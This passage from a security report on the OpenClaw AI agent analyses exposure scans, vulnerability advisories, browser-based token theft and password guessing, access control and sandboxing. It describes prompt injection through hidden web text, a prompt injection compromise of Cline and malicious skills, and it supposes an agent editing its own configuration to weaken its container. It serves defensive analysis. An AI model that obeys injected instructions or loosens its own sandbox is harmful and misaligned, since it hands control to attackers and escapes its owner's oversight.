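| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | Instances seen at any time in the period | More than 30,000 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | Instances, mainly by icon | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses |
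| Reported February 12 | Mynavi News | Results of a Shodan search | 4,765 |
| Reported February 12 | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu | Instances, method unclear | More than 135,000 |
| RSAC 2026 conference | Maor, in Claw Times | Results of a Censys search | Almost 500,000 |
| April 7 | Censys, in Help Net Security | Control panels | 85,478 |
| July | Censys, in Sabin | Control panels | More than 54,000 |
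| Undated | AI Insight Log | Entries on a watchboard | 250,586 |
| Undated | fanweixiao | Entries on a watchboard of the same name | 605,904 |

Even careful scanners revise their totals. In July, Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) reported AI tools of all kinds at over 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The full report in October 2026 lowered the counts for the same months to nearly 268,000 and 164,000. The totals fell by about a tenth, but growth was slightly over 60 percent in both versions, so a trend measured with one method is easier to trust than any single total. Scanners also disagree on which country has the most exposed OpenClaw instances (the United States according to Censys, China according to SecurityScorecard) and on whether the program's default network address caused the exposure.

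### What 12,812 vulnerable instances show about break-ins

On February 9, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SecurityScorecard had found 12,812 exposed instances vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker elsewhere could run commands on the machine. The figure counts vulnerable instances, not break-ins, and it doesn't establish that anyone could take over all of these machines.

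The percentages reported with the number are confusing. SiliconANGLE and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that 63 percent of observed deployments were vulnerable, but 12,812 is 32 percent of the 40,214 instances and 45 percent of the 28,663 addresses. The 63 percent must refer to something else, perhaps a broader set of flaws. The current edition of SecurityScorecard's report lists 15,200 vulnerable instances and gives their share as 35.4 percent. That matches the count if the instances were divided by the report's 42,900 addresses, even though an address can have several instances.

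SecurityScorecard relies on page titles to discuss outdated versions and does not report testing the flaws on the machines it found. Of the 23,505 active panels, 78 percent had one of the two older names in the title. The new name dates from January 29, the same day as a release that fixed three serious flaws. An owner can change a title, and a modified copy of the program may keep an old one, but most panels with an old title were probably running old code. OpenClaw's control panel used to disclose its version number in the data it sent to browsers, which was a more direct way to identify old versions. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026), release 2026.3.31 fixed this. The fix makes vulnerable agents harder to find, both for attackers and for researchers trying to count them.

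However, an agent running old code is not necessarily open to everyone. The best-known of the three flaws lets an attacker steal the owner's token and take control of the agent, but only if the owner clicks a malicious link. This flaw also works when the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, so it endangered agents that no scan could detect. The other two flaws involve a maliciously named project path in the Mac app and an escape from the sandbox, and neither seems usable by a stranger who has only the agent's address. Censys also noted that most of the panels it found still required a token. So 12,812 probably overstates how many agents anyone could take over just by connecting to them, while leaving out some agents that have the flaw.

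The report's evidence on break-ins is weaker still. The first edition linked 549 exposed instances to "prior breach activity". SecurityScorecard uses this term when the organisation hosting an instance appears in records of earlier breaches. Infosecurity Magazine took the figure to mean that attackers were already getting in, but if the host is a large cloud company, its earlier breaches are almost no evidence about a customer's agent. The current edition gives 53,300, nearly a hundred times as many and more than the total number of addresses in the report. A change in how SecurityScorecard matches its records is a much more plausible cause than an increase in break-ins of that size.

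In a follow-up, SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's vice president Jeremy Turner says that plenty of adversaries want to target these agents "if they aren't already". He considers it safe to assume that somebody will try to turn them into a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers. These predictions may well be right, but the follow-up describes no observed break-in.

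O'Reilly's work gives better grounds for concern. Mynavi News reports that he obtained an Anthropic API key, a Telegram bot token, Slack credentials and entire conversation histories through unprotected panels. At least a few exposed panels therefore gave a stranger access to everything the owner had connected. O'Reilly is a researcher, but a thief could have done the same with no more skill. The scans do not show how many of the 40,214 instances were unprotected in this way.

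The figure of 12,812 is still useful because it indicates that thousands of owners had not installed a fix available for about ten days. It also comes with a list of addresses, which a hosting company could use to warn its customers.

### What 470 advisories measure

Advisories, which are published notices of security flaws, are another imperfect measure of danger. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University collected 470 of them filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They assigned each to one of ten attack surfaces, the places where an attacker can interact with the system, and used the code changes in the fixes as evidence of the design mistakes behind the flaws. They also mapped each surface to the stages of an attack where it is useful, from getting malicious text into the system to damaging the machine.

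The advisories arrived in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by February 16, a little over four a day. Another 150 followed between February 17 and 28, more than twelve a day, while the maintainers were still merging fixes from the audit. From the start of March to April 15 there were 247 more, about five a day. The rate probably spiked in late February because more people were looking for flaws in a program that had just become famous. New code also brings new flaws, but that doesn't explain why the rate tripled for twelve days and then fell.

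| Attack surface | Share in February (190 advisories) | Share in April (470 advisories) | Number in April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | 21.1% | 25.7% | 121 |
| Message channels | 18.4% | 25.3% | 119 |
| Command policy | 24.2% | 16.4% | 77 |
| Tool calls | 21.1% | 14.7% | 69 |
| Container boundary | 8.9% | 8.3% | 39 |
| Plug-ins and skills | 3.7% | 6.0% | 28 |
| The model's context | 2.6% | 2.3% | 11 |
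| Operating system, model provider and links between agents | 0% | 1.3% | 6 |

Suwansathit and colleagues describe the 190 advisories in the February column as the initial audit, but the first wave had only 73 and the first two together had 223. The shifts between the columns are therefore best treated as approximate.

The way the code is divided also affects the shares. OpenClaw has 15 adapters for messaging services, and each one checks for itself who sent a message. A recurring mistake in these checks is relying on an identity field that the sender can change. If all the adapters shared one check, this mistake might have led to a single advisory instead of many. Similarly, the command policy's one wrong assumption about parsing commands led to dozens of advisories.

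Counting advisories can also understate the danger. Suwansathit and colleagues show that the vulnerabilities in three advisories, each rated moderate or high, can be chained to get from a tool call to running code on the host without authentication. An owner who ranked the three separately might put off fixing any of them.

These advisory counts don't measure attacks. Researchers file an advisory when they find a flaw that the vendor can fix, whether or not anyone has exploited it. In the GCVE entry for the leaked version number, for instance, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". Prompt injection hardly appears, partly because OpenClaw's security policy mostly excludes it, and the share of advisories for the model's context would stay low even if such attacks happened every day. The counts are more useful to OpenClaw's programmers, who have good reason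 to work on the gateway first because it has the most advisories rated critical (7) and high (47).

### Direct evidence of attacks

Decoys come closer to measuring attacks, because nobody has a legitimate reason to contact them. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security researchers' observations of internet attacks, searched one decoy's records for requests that mentioned OpenClaw, Clawdbot, Claude, OpenAI or the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It found 52 between March 10 and April 13, 2026, or about three every two days. That total covers all five names, so the number for OpenClaw alone is smaller.

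In a separate diary, a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center examined 14 days of logs from a small web server with a few low-traffic sites. Besides the usual automated probes, the logs also contained systematic searches for MCP servers, configuration files of AI assistants and locally run language models. The server had none of these, so whoever sent the probes was evidently trying addresses without knowing what was there. An exposed agent would probably receive similar probes before long.

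These requests show that people are looking for agents, but not what they do when they find one. A decoy that imitated a working agent could show this. It might offer a control panel, store an API key that raises an alarm when used, and read a mailbox whose address attackers can easily find. The panel would record strangers trying to give orders, and the mailbox would record attempts at prompt injection. The mailbox record would be particularly important for the many agents that are not exposed.

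Records of known exploitation are stronger evidence than probes. Censys reports that four of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of actively exploited vulnerabilities are in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. Langflow is not a desktop agent, but its exploitation shows that attackers target software that connects models to other systems. Another workflow tool, n8n, is the most widely exposed product in Censys's data. About 77,000 of its nearly 114,000 exposed installations were running versions affected by a recent critical flaw, though Sabin notes that this does not establish that an attacker could exploit them.

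Some of the best-known attacks on OpenClaw were demonstrations by researchers. Case studies from MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, include two of these, a poisoned skill and an attack using the one-click flaw. The skill passed 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researcher had exploited weaknesses in an interface to make it seem trustworthy, so the download figure is a poor guide to how many people ran it. Criminals have also used malicious skills. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes skills that included two programs for stealing data from Macs.

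Claw Times connects OpenClaw's weak central control to a February 22 listing on BreachForums, a forum where criminals trade stolen data. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, so a listing counts as a compromise only if the victim or an investigator confirms it.

The attack on the coding agent Cline is a documented compromise. Thousands of machines received an unwanted copy of OpenClaw, and they were compromised by the definition above because an outsider had decided what software they installed. But all of these compromises resulted from a single successful prompt injection, against a model that Cline's developers were using. The attack did not require a prompt injection against the users' own agents.

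Internet scans reveal very little about coding and consumer agents. Claude Code and Codex normally run in a programmer's terminal or editor and have no public control panel, while Muse runs in Meta's cloud. At most, a scan can find an MCP server that such an agent might use. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports Censys's count of 12,520 such servers on 8,758 addresses, all accepting connections without credentials. The count does not distinguish servers that offer weather reports from those that offer a company's customer records. OpenClaw dominates the exposure statistics partly because it is popular and partly because its control panel makes it easy to count.

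### Measuring hidden instructions on web pages

Scans of control panels cannot detect attacks that arrive as text. Researchers can look for these attacks by searching a large collection of saved web pages for sentences addressed to AI systems, especially sentences hidden from human readers. They then have to sort the results by hand or with a model, because a sentence such as "ignore your instructions" may come from an attack, a joke, a test, an attempt to improve a search ranking or an article about prompt injection.

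Even a well-sorted count of hidden instructions on public web pages would not measure how many agents follow them. One instruction on a page that thousands of agents read each day matters more than a million on pages no agent visits. Such a count also leaves out email, shared documents and chat messages, where an attacker can choose the victim. It may miss some web pages too, because an attacker who can recognise an agent's visit may show the instruction only to the agent, so a saved copy of the page looks harmless.

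The number of malicious texts an agent reads can matter as much as the quality of its model. If an agent meets one attack a month, and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of success (the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest that OpenClaw's documentation cites), the chance of at least one success in a year is about 6 percent. With ten attacks a month, it is about 45 percent. At the 8.5 percent rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attack a month gives about 66 percent. The contestants were trying hard, so most malicious text on the web is probably less effective, although an attacker who studies a particular victim could do better. These figures are only illustrative because the actual number of attacks per month is unknown.

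### The missing denominators

Calculating the share of OpenClaw installations with exposed panels requires the total number of installations. The 54,000 exposed panels in Censys's latest count would be about 11 percent of 500,000 installations, or about 1 percent of five million. GitHub stars can't establish the total, and downloads are only a little better. Muse's 2.5 million early downloads, for example, include people who tried it once and may count the same person on two devices.

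Attacks through text should be counted against the number of emails, pages and documents that agents read, with a record of the tools each agent could use at the time. A hundred malicious emails are much less dangerous to agents that can only summarise than to agents that can run commands. Vendors are in the best position to collect these numbers. Meta runs the machines that Muse works on and could publish the number of active accounts, actions blocked by its filters and confirmed compromises. OpenClaw's foundation could invite owners to send an anonymous weekly report of their version and main settings, though the owners who agreed would probably be more careful than the rest.

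The rate of compromise needs a different denominator, the number of agents examined, because a lack of reported break-ins means little if nobody has looked. A hosting company could choose 300 vulnerable instances at random from a scan and, with the owners' permission, check them for unfamiliar logins, commands and token use. If it found no compromises, and its checks were good enough to detect one, it could be 95 percent confident that the true rate among such instances was below about 1 percent.

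## Deciding who can connect to the agent and give it orders

Whether a stranger who finds an agent can give it orders depends on the network address the agent listens on, whether connections require a secret, whether web pages may connect, and which message senders the agent treats as the user. Several of OpenClaw's flaws in this area came from the assumption that anything connecting from the owner's machine must be acting for the owner.

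### The network address

A computer sends and receives data through several network interfaces, such as its Wi-Fi adapter and Ethernet port. One interface, loopback, exists only in software and lets programs on the same machine talk to each other at the address 127.0.0.1, or localhost. Other computers cannot connect to a program that listens only on loopback. If the program listens on 0.0.0.0 instead, it accepts connections through every interface. Anyone on the same Wi-Fi can then try to connect to it on a laptop in a café, and anyone on the internet can try to connect to it on a rented server with a public address, unless a firewall blocks them.

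OpenClaw's *Network exposure* lists loopback as the gateway's default on a regular installation. Owners often want to reach the agent from a phone. For this, the project recommends Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network, instead of opening the gateway to the whole local network. Tailscale receives the phone's connection and passes it to the gateway, which still listens only on loopback.

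An owner who does open the gateway cannot always rely on the firewall. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, forwards traffic to them through its own rules, so blocking a port in the computer's ordinary firewall settings may have no effect if Docker has opened it.

### Whether OpenClaw listened everywhere by default

OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist*, from an unofficial site, says gateways are accessible from the internet because they listen on 0.0.0.0 by default. Companies that scan for exposed agents also disagree about the default. Oasis Security, which examined the gateway closely, says in *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) that it listens on localhost by default. TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* says the same, but it is reporting Oasis's work, not independent evidence.

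For a regular installation, Oasis is almost certainly right. The current documentation supports it, and so does a change to the project's security policy, OpenClaw's *docs: recommend loopback-only gateway bind*, which names loopback as the default and warns against public exposure. An advisory in the database of GitLab, a code-hosting company, also describes a gateway that listens only locally. It covers versions up to 2026.2.9, including those in use during the first large scans, but one sentence in an advisory is weak evidence about the earliest releases. *Network Security*, an unsigned guide to the code, lists a last-resort fallback from loopback to 0.0.0.0. But it also says that the gateway stops with an error if loopback mode produces any other address, so the fallback should not expose anyone.

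A container has its own loopback interface, separate from the host computer's, so with Docker's usual networking, even the owner's browser can't reach a gateway that listens only on that interface. OpenClaw's network documentation says that a gateway in a container therefore listens on 0.0.0.0 unless the owner sets something else, and the project's security overview calls this a deliberate exception to its safe defaults. OpenClaw's *Configuration*, however, says the loopback default applies in Docker too and tells owners to change it if they cannot connect. This note may be left over from an older version. Either way, a gateway that is reachable through Docker's usual networking ends up listening on every interface in its container.

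That alone does not put it on the internet, because the standard image opens no port on the host computer. The owner has to open one when starting the container. Docker's short form of the instruction opens the port on all of the host's network interfaces, and a longer form restricts it to the host's loopback interface.

A gateway that listens only on loopback can also become public. Owners often put a reverse proxy, a server that accepts outside connections and passes them on, in front of a program. If the proxy runs on the same machine, its connections reach the gateway over loopback. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's connector for BlueBubbles, which handles iMessage. The connector accepted anything from loopback without a password, including requests that a proxy had forwarded from the internet. The gateway now checks for the headers that proxies add and refuses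 most connections from a proxy the owner has not configured.

The reports that blame the default are therefore wrong about regular installations but partly right about containers. The number of exposed panels that ran in containers is unknown.

| How the gateway becomes reachable | Who made it so | What the vendor can fairly be expected to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner changes the address on a regular installation | The owner | Refuse to start without a secret |
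| The owner opens a port to a container | The vendor chose the address, the owner opened the port | Give instructions that open the port only to the host machine |
| A hosting company supplies a ready-made setup | The hosting company | Reject example secrets and flag weakened settings |
| A proxy or tunnel forwards connections | The owner | Treat forwarded connections as coming from outside |

The quick-start code from E2B, which runs programs in cloud sandboxes, is a real example of the third row. It turns on control-page settings that are labeled insecure in a comment in the code. If the customer has not supplied a token, it also uses a fixed one printed in the instructions, so anyone who has read them knows the token.

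OpenClaw's policy on vulnerability reports, in *docs(security): clarify shared-agent trust boundaries*, puts "Public Internet Exposure" out of scope. This is fair when an owner changed the address against the manual's advice. It is less convincing for a container, where the vendor chose the address knowing that people would open a port to it.

### Requiring a secret

OpenClaw requires authentication by default, and its setup generates a random token even if the gateway listens only on loopback, because other people may have accounts on the same computer and some programs on it should not have access to the agent. The gateway will not start if it listens beyond loopback without authentication. It also rejects empty secrets, the words "undefined" and "null" (which a faulty script may insert in place of a real value), and placeholders copied from published examples. An owner can still switch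 authentication off for local use, but the setup does not offer this option.

A program that presents the token to the gateway's HTTP interface gets full operator access, even if it requests narrower access. An owner who wants a small script to post one daily reminder has to trust that script with full control of the agent.

The check can also fail. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, versions before 2026.2.2 skipped the gateway's check of which device was connecting if the request contained a token, without first verifying that the token was valid. OSV rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. GitLab's *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026) describes another flaw, in which changing a stolen token did not disconnect sessions that were already open, so a thief who was connected at the time could stay connected.

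### Two ways in through the browser

The gateway's control panel keeps the token in the owner's browser. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) describes a flaw in the panel, CVE-2026-25253. The panel's page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address on loading without checking it, and sent the stored token. If the owner opened a link containing an attacker's address, the attacker received the token and could use it to loosen the sandbox and tool settings and then run commands. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that the maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29.

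GitLab notes that listening only on loopback did not protect the victim, because the victim's own browser made the outgoing connection. The attacker could also send orders in through the browser, since browsers let a web page open a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, to a program on the visitor's own machine. A malicious page can use that connection to present the stolen token to the local gateway.

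The page should have sent the token only to the gateway that issued it and asked before connecting to an unfamiliar address. The damage was worse because the token let its holder weaken the protections as well as give orders. OpenClaw now gives each browser a cryptographic key that never crosses the network, and a new browser elsewhere needs the owner's approval even if it has the token. Programs that use the HTTP interface still need only the token.

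The second flaw, ClawJacked, required no theft because a website could guess the gateway's password. In Oasis Security's example, a developer who has protected the gateway with a password visits a malicious website. A script on the page opens a WebSocket to the gateway. Browsers allow this even though they restrict ordinary requests to other sites. The script then tries hundreds of passwords per second. The gateway limited failed attempts from other computers but did not limit, count or log local ones. After a correct guess, the script registers as a trusted device, which the gateway approves automatically because the connection is local. The page can then give the agent orders and read its configuration and logs.

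Oasis demonstrated all of this in its own lab and reports no criminal use. The maintainers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within a day. The attack only works against a guessable password, so an owner who kept a random token was not at risk from guessing. Oasis's description of OpenClaw as "trivially vulnerable to hijacking from any website the developer visits" is therefore too broad.

Since the fix, the gateway limits attempts from browsers even when they arrive over loopback. It recognizes browsers because they report which website a page came from, and the page's script cannot change that. Owners can also list the websites allowed to connect. Local programs outside the browser remain exempt from the limit so that nobody can lock out the owner's command line. The gateway only delays these programs after failed attempts, which, according to the documentation, does not stop a program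 that opens many connections at once. Local devices are still approved automatically by default. These choices are easier to defend now that web pages face a limit, because a malicious program running under the owner's account could often read the token from a file anyway.

The same trust in local connections caused at least one more flaw. OSV's *GHSA-6mqc-jqh6-x8fc* (2026) records a March fix for the gateway's canvas, which serves web pages made by the agent. Local requests to the canvas had skipped authentication.

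### Guessing a password and guessing a token

Trying all N possibilities at r guesses per second takes N/r seconds, and on average the right one turns up halfway through. Oasis measured hundreds of guesses per second, and the table below uses 300.

OpenClaw's configuration reference lists a limit of ten failed attempts in a minute, followed by a five-minute lockout. An attacker who triggers the lockout every time gets ten guesses per five minutes, or 2,880 a day. An attacker who makes only nine guesses a minute never triggers it and gets 12,960 a day, so the table uses that rate.

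| Secret | Possibilities | Time to try them all at 300 per second | Time to try them all at 9 per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A password on a list of 100,000 common ones | 100,000 | 6 minutes | 8 days |
| A password on a list of 10 million | 10 million | 9 hours | 2 years |
| Eight lowercase letters chosen at random | 209 billion | 22 years | 44,000 years |
| A token of 24 random hexadecimal digits | 8 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁸ years | 2 × 10²² years |

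The malicious page has to stay open the whole time. A forgotten browser tab could realistically stay open for six minutes but usually not for eight days, so the limit protects many mediocre passwords. It helps much less if the password is among the first hundred on the list, because trying those takes about eleven minutes even at the slower rate.

The third row applies to passwords of eight random letters, which people rarely choose. They pick names, words and dates, which puts their passwords in the first two rows. A token needs no limit. OpenClaw's security audit warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters, and the command its documentation suggests produces 64 hexadecimal digits.

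The gateway counts failed guesses separately for each website. If the count were shared, any hostile page could lock the owner out of the control panel by deliberately guessing wrong, but separate counts give an attacker more guesses for each additional website they control. A vendor can avoid most of this trade-off by generating the secret itself. The token must still be protected from theft, since CVE-2026-25253 worked regardless of the token's length.

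### Which senders count as the user

Someone who gives orders through a chat service never sees the gateway's token. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages. The gateway can require unknown senders to pair, accept only senders on an allowlist, admit anyone, or ignore all direct messages. Pairing is the default on most channels. To admit anyone, the owner must both choose the open policy and put a wildcard in the allowlist, so this is unlikely to happen by accident.

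Suppose the owner's brother wants to use the agent over Telegram. The gateway replies to his first message with an eight-character code and does not process the message. He reads the code to the owner over the phone, and the owner uses it to approve the request. The code mainly serves to identify the brother's request. If a stranger wrote at the same time using the brother's name and photo, that request would have a different code. The owner loses this protection by approving a request because it looks familiar, without checking the code.

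Codes expire after an hour, and only three requests can wait on each channel. The cap keeps strangers from flooding the owner with requests, but three pending requests from strangers can block the brother's until a code expires. Approval covers only direct messages, so it does not let him give orders in a group chat.

According to OpenClaw's pairing page, if no owner is set, the first approved sender becomes the owner for privileged commands and approval prompts, which the user may not expect. This is convenient when people pair their own phone first, but if they test the feature with a brother, he gets the right to approve commands on their computer. A safer setup would show the prompt "Is this you?" before the first approval.

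A few channels skip pairing. On ClickClack, a workspace chat service, the agent trusts every workspace member by default, so anyone who can invite members to the workspace can also give people access to the agent.

An allowlist works only if it identifies people by something they cannot change. Chat services give each account a permanent identifier, usually a long number, and let its holder choose a display name. If the list contains the name "Anna Berg", anyone in the same Slack workspace can adopt that name and pass the check, and the real Anna loses access if she changes hers. Owners may still prefer names because they can type them from memory but have to look up identifiers. OpenClaw allows matching by name on eight services, but only through a setting called "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching", which its documentation advises against using in production. This is a reasonable way to offer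 a risky option, because anyone who turns it on has to read the warning in its name.

The sender check also verifies only who sent a message, not who wrote all the text in it. When an approved sender replies to a stranger's post in a group, the model also receives the quoted post by default.

### Several senders in one conversation

By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session, the running conversation from which it builds the model's context. This lets an owner start a task on WhatsApp and continue it on Telegram without explaining it again. But if a second person also messages the agent, the same default can leak one person's messages to the other. If the owner discusses a job offer in the morning and in the afternoon the owner's brother asks what is new, the job offer is already in the context the model uses to answer him. The United Nations University's *From laptop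 to organization* calls this the most direct risk of sharing an OpenClaw installation, and adds that one user might also see another's files and API keys.

Owners can give each sender on each channel a separate session. This keeps the job offer out of the brother's context, but his session still uses the same agent with the same tools, so he can ask it to open a file in the owner's folder. He may also be able to ask for the other conversation, because OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that an agent outside a sandbox can by default list, read and search every session on the gateway. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* treated this kind of exposure as a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.14, though a minor one for people who trust each other. The fix included a setting to restrict access, which now defaults to its least restrictive value.

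OpenClaw's position is that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority, and that a session's identifier only directs messages to the right conversation. This position is consistent, but an owner who has just approved a brother probably doesn't know about it. OpenClaw's security audit recommends separate sessions when it detects several senders, but this helps only owners who run the audit. It would be better to raise the issue when the owner approves a second account. The software cannot determine whether that account belongs to another person or is the owner's second phone, but it could prompt the owner to say which, and separate the sessions unless the owner confirms that both accounts belong to the same person.

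### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

OpenClaw 2.0 brought a new setup process and shared cloud sessions. Open Source For You's *OpenClaw 2.0 Revamps Personal AI Agent Setup* identifies the release as version 2026.8.1. If a network installation would expose the agent without authentication, the setup now stops it before changing anything, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

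The gateway itself refuses to start in much the same case, but an earlier refusal is still better because someone facing an error from a half-finished installation is likely to search for whatever setting makes it go away. However, the check only requires a secret to exist, so a weak password passes, and it does not cover a tunnel that the owner adds a month later.

Shared sessions let several people work with one agent. The owner or an administrator decides whether each person may read, suggest changes or take part directly. To tell people apart, the gateway needs a sign-in service that verifies their identities, such as Tailscale or a suitable proxy. A shared token cannot identify individuals because everyone uses the same one.

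OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* states that session ownership and visibility are not security boundaries. They apply only to the conversation, while the agent's tools, files and credentials are shared across the whole gateway. A colleague with permission to write in one session can ask the agent for a document that somebody else used in another, and the agent may well be able to open it. Draft sessions are hidden from colleagues' sidebars but still appear in an administrator's. A session's creator can also make it public, which lets anyone with its web address read the conversation, including later messages, without signing in.

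Companies can set stricter limits by assigning named roles. A role can restrict which agents a guest may use and require the guest's new sessions to run in a sandbox. But an agent outside the sandbox can still read the guest's transcripts, and the project describes roles as a way to organise people who already trust each other.

People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. According to OpenClaw, its "fleet" command can set up one container for each customer or group, with its own credentials, stored data and network. The project still labels the command experimental.

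## Limiting what the agent can run and when it must ask

Even an agent that takes orders only from its owner can choose a command the owner would not have chosen. A vendor can limit the consequences with a sandbox, a command allowlist or approval prompts. The operating system enforces a sandbox while the command runs, whereas the agent's code applies an allowlist or a prompt before the command starts.

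Allowlists and prompts have no effect once a command is running. According to OpenClaw, approvals reduce the risk of accidental execution, but an approved command can change any file the machine's permissions allow. Only a sandbox limits a command approved by mistake.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox restricts which parts of the disk commands can access. When an owner turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, commands use a separate workspace by default instead of the agent's usual one, and they can't change the container's system files. The owner can share more folders as read-only or writable. According to OpenClaw's guide to sandboxing, the software by default blocks sharing of system folders and the places in a home directory where programs usually keep passwords and keys. Read-only sharing prevents a command from deleting the owner's invoices, but the command can still copy them and, if it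 has a network connection, send them elsewhere.

OpenClaw's container has no network connection by default, so commands inside it cannot upload files or download programs. A list of permitted destinations is more flexible. Docker's *Default security posture* describes sandboxes for coding agents that block all ordinary outgoing connections unless a rule allows the destination. The same policy covers the lookups that turn a site's name into an address, which matters because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. A list still leaves some risk, because a site the agent needs may also accept uploads from anyone.

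Commands often start other programs, called child processes. A tool that builds software may start dozens. If the limits applied only to the first program, any script could escape them by starting a second one, so the operating system has to pass the limits on to child processes. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* states that the operating system applies the limits to every shell command in Claude Code's sandbox and to all child processes.

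Vendors can build this boundary in several ways, but stronger boundaries generally block more of the access that makes an agent useful on a person's own computer.

| Method | Protection | Lost function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate user account | The operating system keeps the agent out of other accounts' private files, but the network usually stays open | The owner's logged-in browser and saved passwords |
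| Operating-system rules | The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks what each process may open or connect to | Few functions at first, but a new tool may need a new rule |
| Container | Commands get their own view of files, processes and network, but share the host's kernel | The owner's installed programs and any folder the owner has not shared |
| Virtual machine | Commands run on a separate kernel, so a flaw in it does not directly expose the host | Direct use of the owner's applications, plus memory and disk space |

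Products often combine these methods. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, uses three Linux kernel features, according to NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026). Landlock restricts access to files, seccomp restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel, and network namespaces give the program its own set of network connections.

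Combining sandbox layers can also cause trouble. Codex has a mode that limits where its commands can write, but on Linux this mode needs kernel features that an outer container may forbid. OpenClaw warns that Codex's commands can then fail before the shell starts. An owner who sees that error may well remove one of the two layers, with little in the error message to help them choose which.

None of the four methods protects an account if its owner has put the token inside the boundary. For example, an agent in a virtual machine can still delete a mailbox if it has permission.

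### What went wrong in OpenClaw's containers

Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected, 39 concern the container boundary, including two rated critical and 14 rated high. The best-documented mistake was that OpenClaw passed its container settings to Docker without checking them. OpenClaw relied on Docker's defaults, which isolate containers reasonably well, but a setting could override them to share sensitive parts of the host, join the host's network or switch off the kernel's protections.

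The programmers had assumed that the settings came from the owner. But Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the settings could also come from a malicious plug-in, an altered configuration file or an agent able to edit its own configuration. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests that the programmers had left the check out rather than written a faulty one.

The sandboxed browser had a similar problem. Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on, normally runs each web page's code in its own sandbox. OpenClaw's container started Chromium with that protection off, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25421 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), which rates the flaw as medium. A malicious page that exploited a bug in Chromium's page-display code could then have reached the rest of the container without a second bug. The maintainers planned a fix for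 version 2026.2.21 that keeps Chromium's own sandbox on unless the owner deliberately disables it.

These flaws are a reason to update, but a container is still worth using, because an attacker who escapes the sandbox gains roughly the access that a command already has in a default OpenClaw installation.

### Which products isolate commands by default

OpenClaw 2.0 still leaves sandboxing off by default, according to a post-release edition of OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* and a report on the new version by the technology site TechSpot. By contrast, Franzen's article on OpenClaw 2.0 describes NanoClaw, a smaller alternative, as built around containers, which makes isolation part of how the agent runs.

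According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code's optional sandbox is turned on but a component it needs is missing, the program shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless the user changes a setting to make it refuse. In the comparable case in OpenClaw, where the owner has turned on the sandbox but not built the container image it needs, the command fails by default, with instructions for building the image. OpenClaw's default is safer, because a user who turns on a sandbox and misses the warning will believe the protection is on.

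| Product | Isolation of commands | Outgoing connections | Review before a command runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw 2.0 | Off | Open | None |
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | Off until the user enables it | Open | A model reviews risky types of action |
| Claude Code for Enterprise customers | Off until someone enables it | Open | The user approves, though Anthropic plans to change this |
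| Claude Code in Docker's sandbox | On | Blocked unless a rule allows them | Depends on Claude Code's settings |
| OpenClaw in NemoClaw | On | Blocked unless the policy lists them | An operator can approve or deny connections |

Claude Code and OpenClaw can both run inside a boundary that someone else has configured in advance (last two rows), but in both cases the user has to know that the additional product exists.

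In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. OpenClaw's maintainers complain that the researchers ran the agents with administrator rights, disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". The complaint is fair about the disabled guardrails and probably about the administrator rights, but a new installation does have broad shell access and no sandbox.

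### Whether the reasons for leaving isolation off hold up

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states the vendors' case most clearly. It calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

According to OpenClaw's own guide, the owner has to install Docker and build a container image before using the sandbox. The default container lacks Node, a program that some skills need. Installing it from inside the container fails because there is no network, the system files are read-only and the command lacks administrator rights. API keys set on the computer also do not carry over into the container. Someone who turned on the sandbox and then asked for a chart could easily get an error message and conclude that the agent was broken.

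These drawbacks come partly from the work that vendors leave to users. Docker's sandbox starts with a network policy, and NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* describes a policy file that comes with a basic list of permitted destinations. When an agent needs a destination that is not on the list, an operator can allow it on the spot. This decision is also easier than most approval prompts, because judging a web address takes less skill than judging a shell command.

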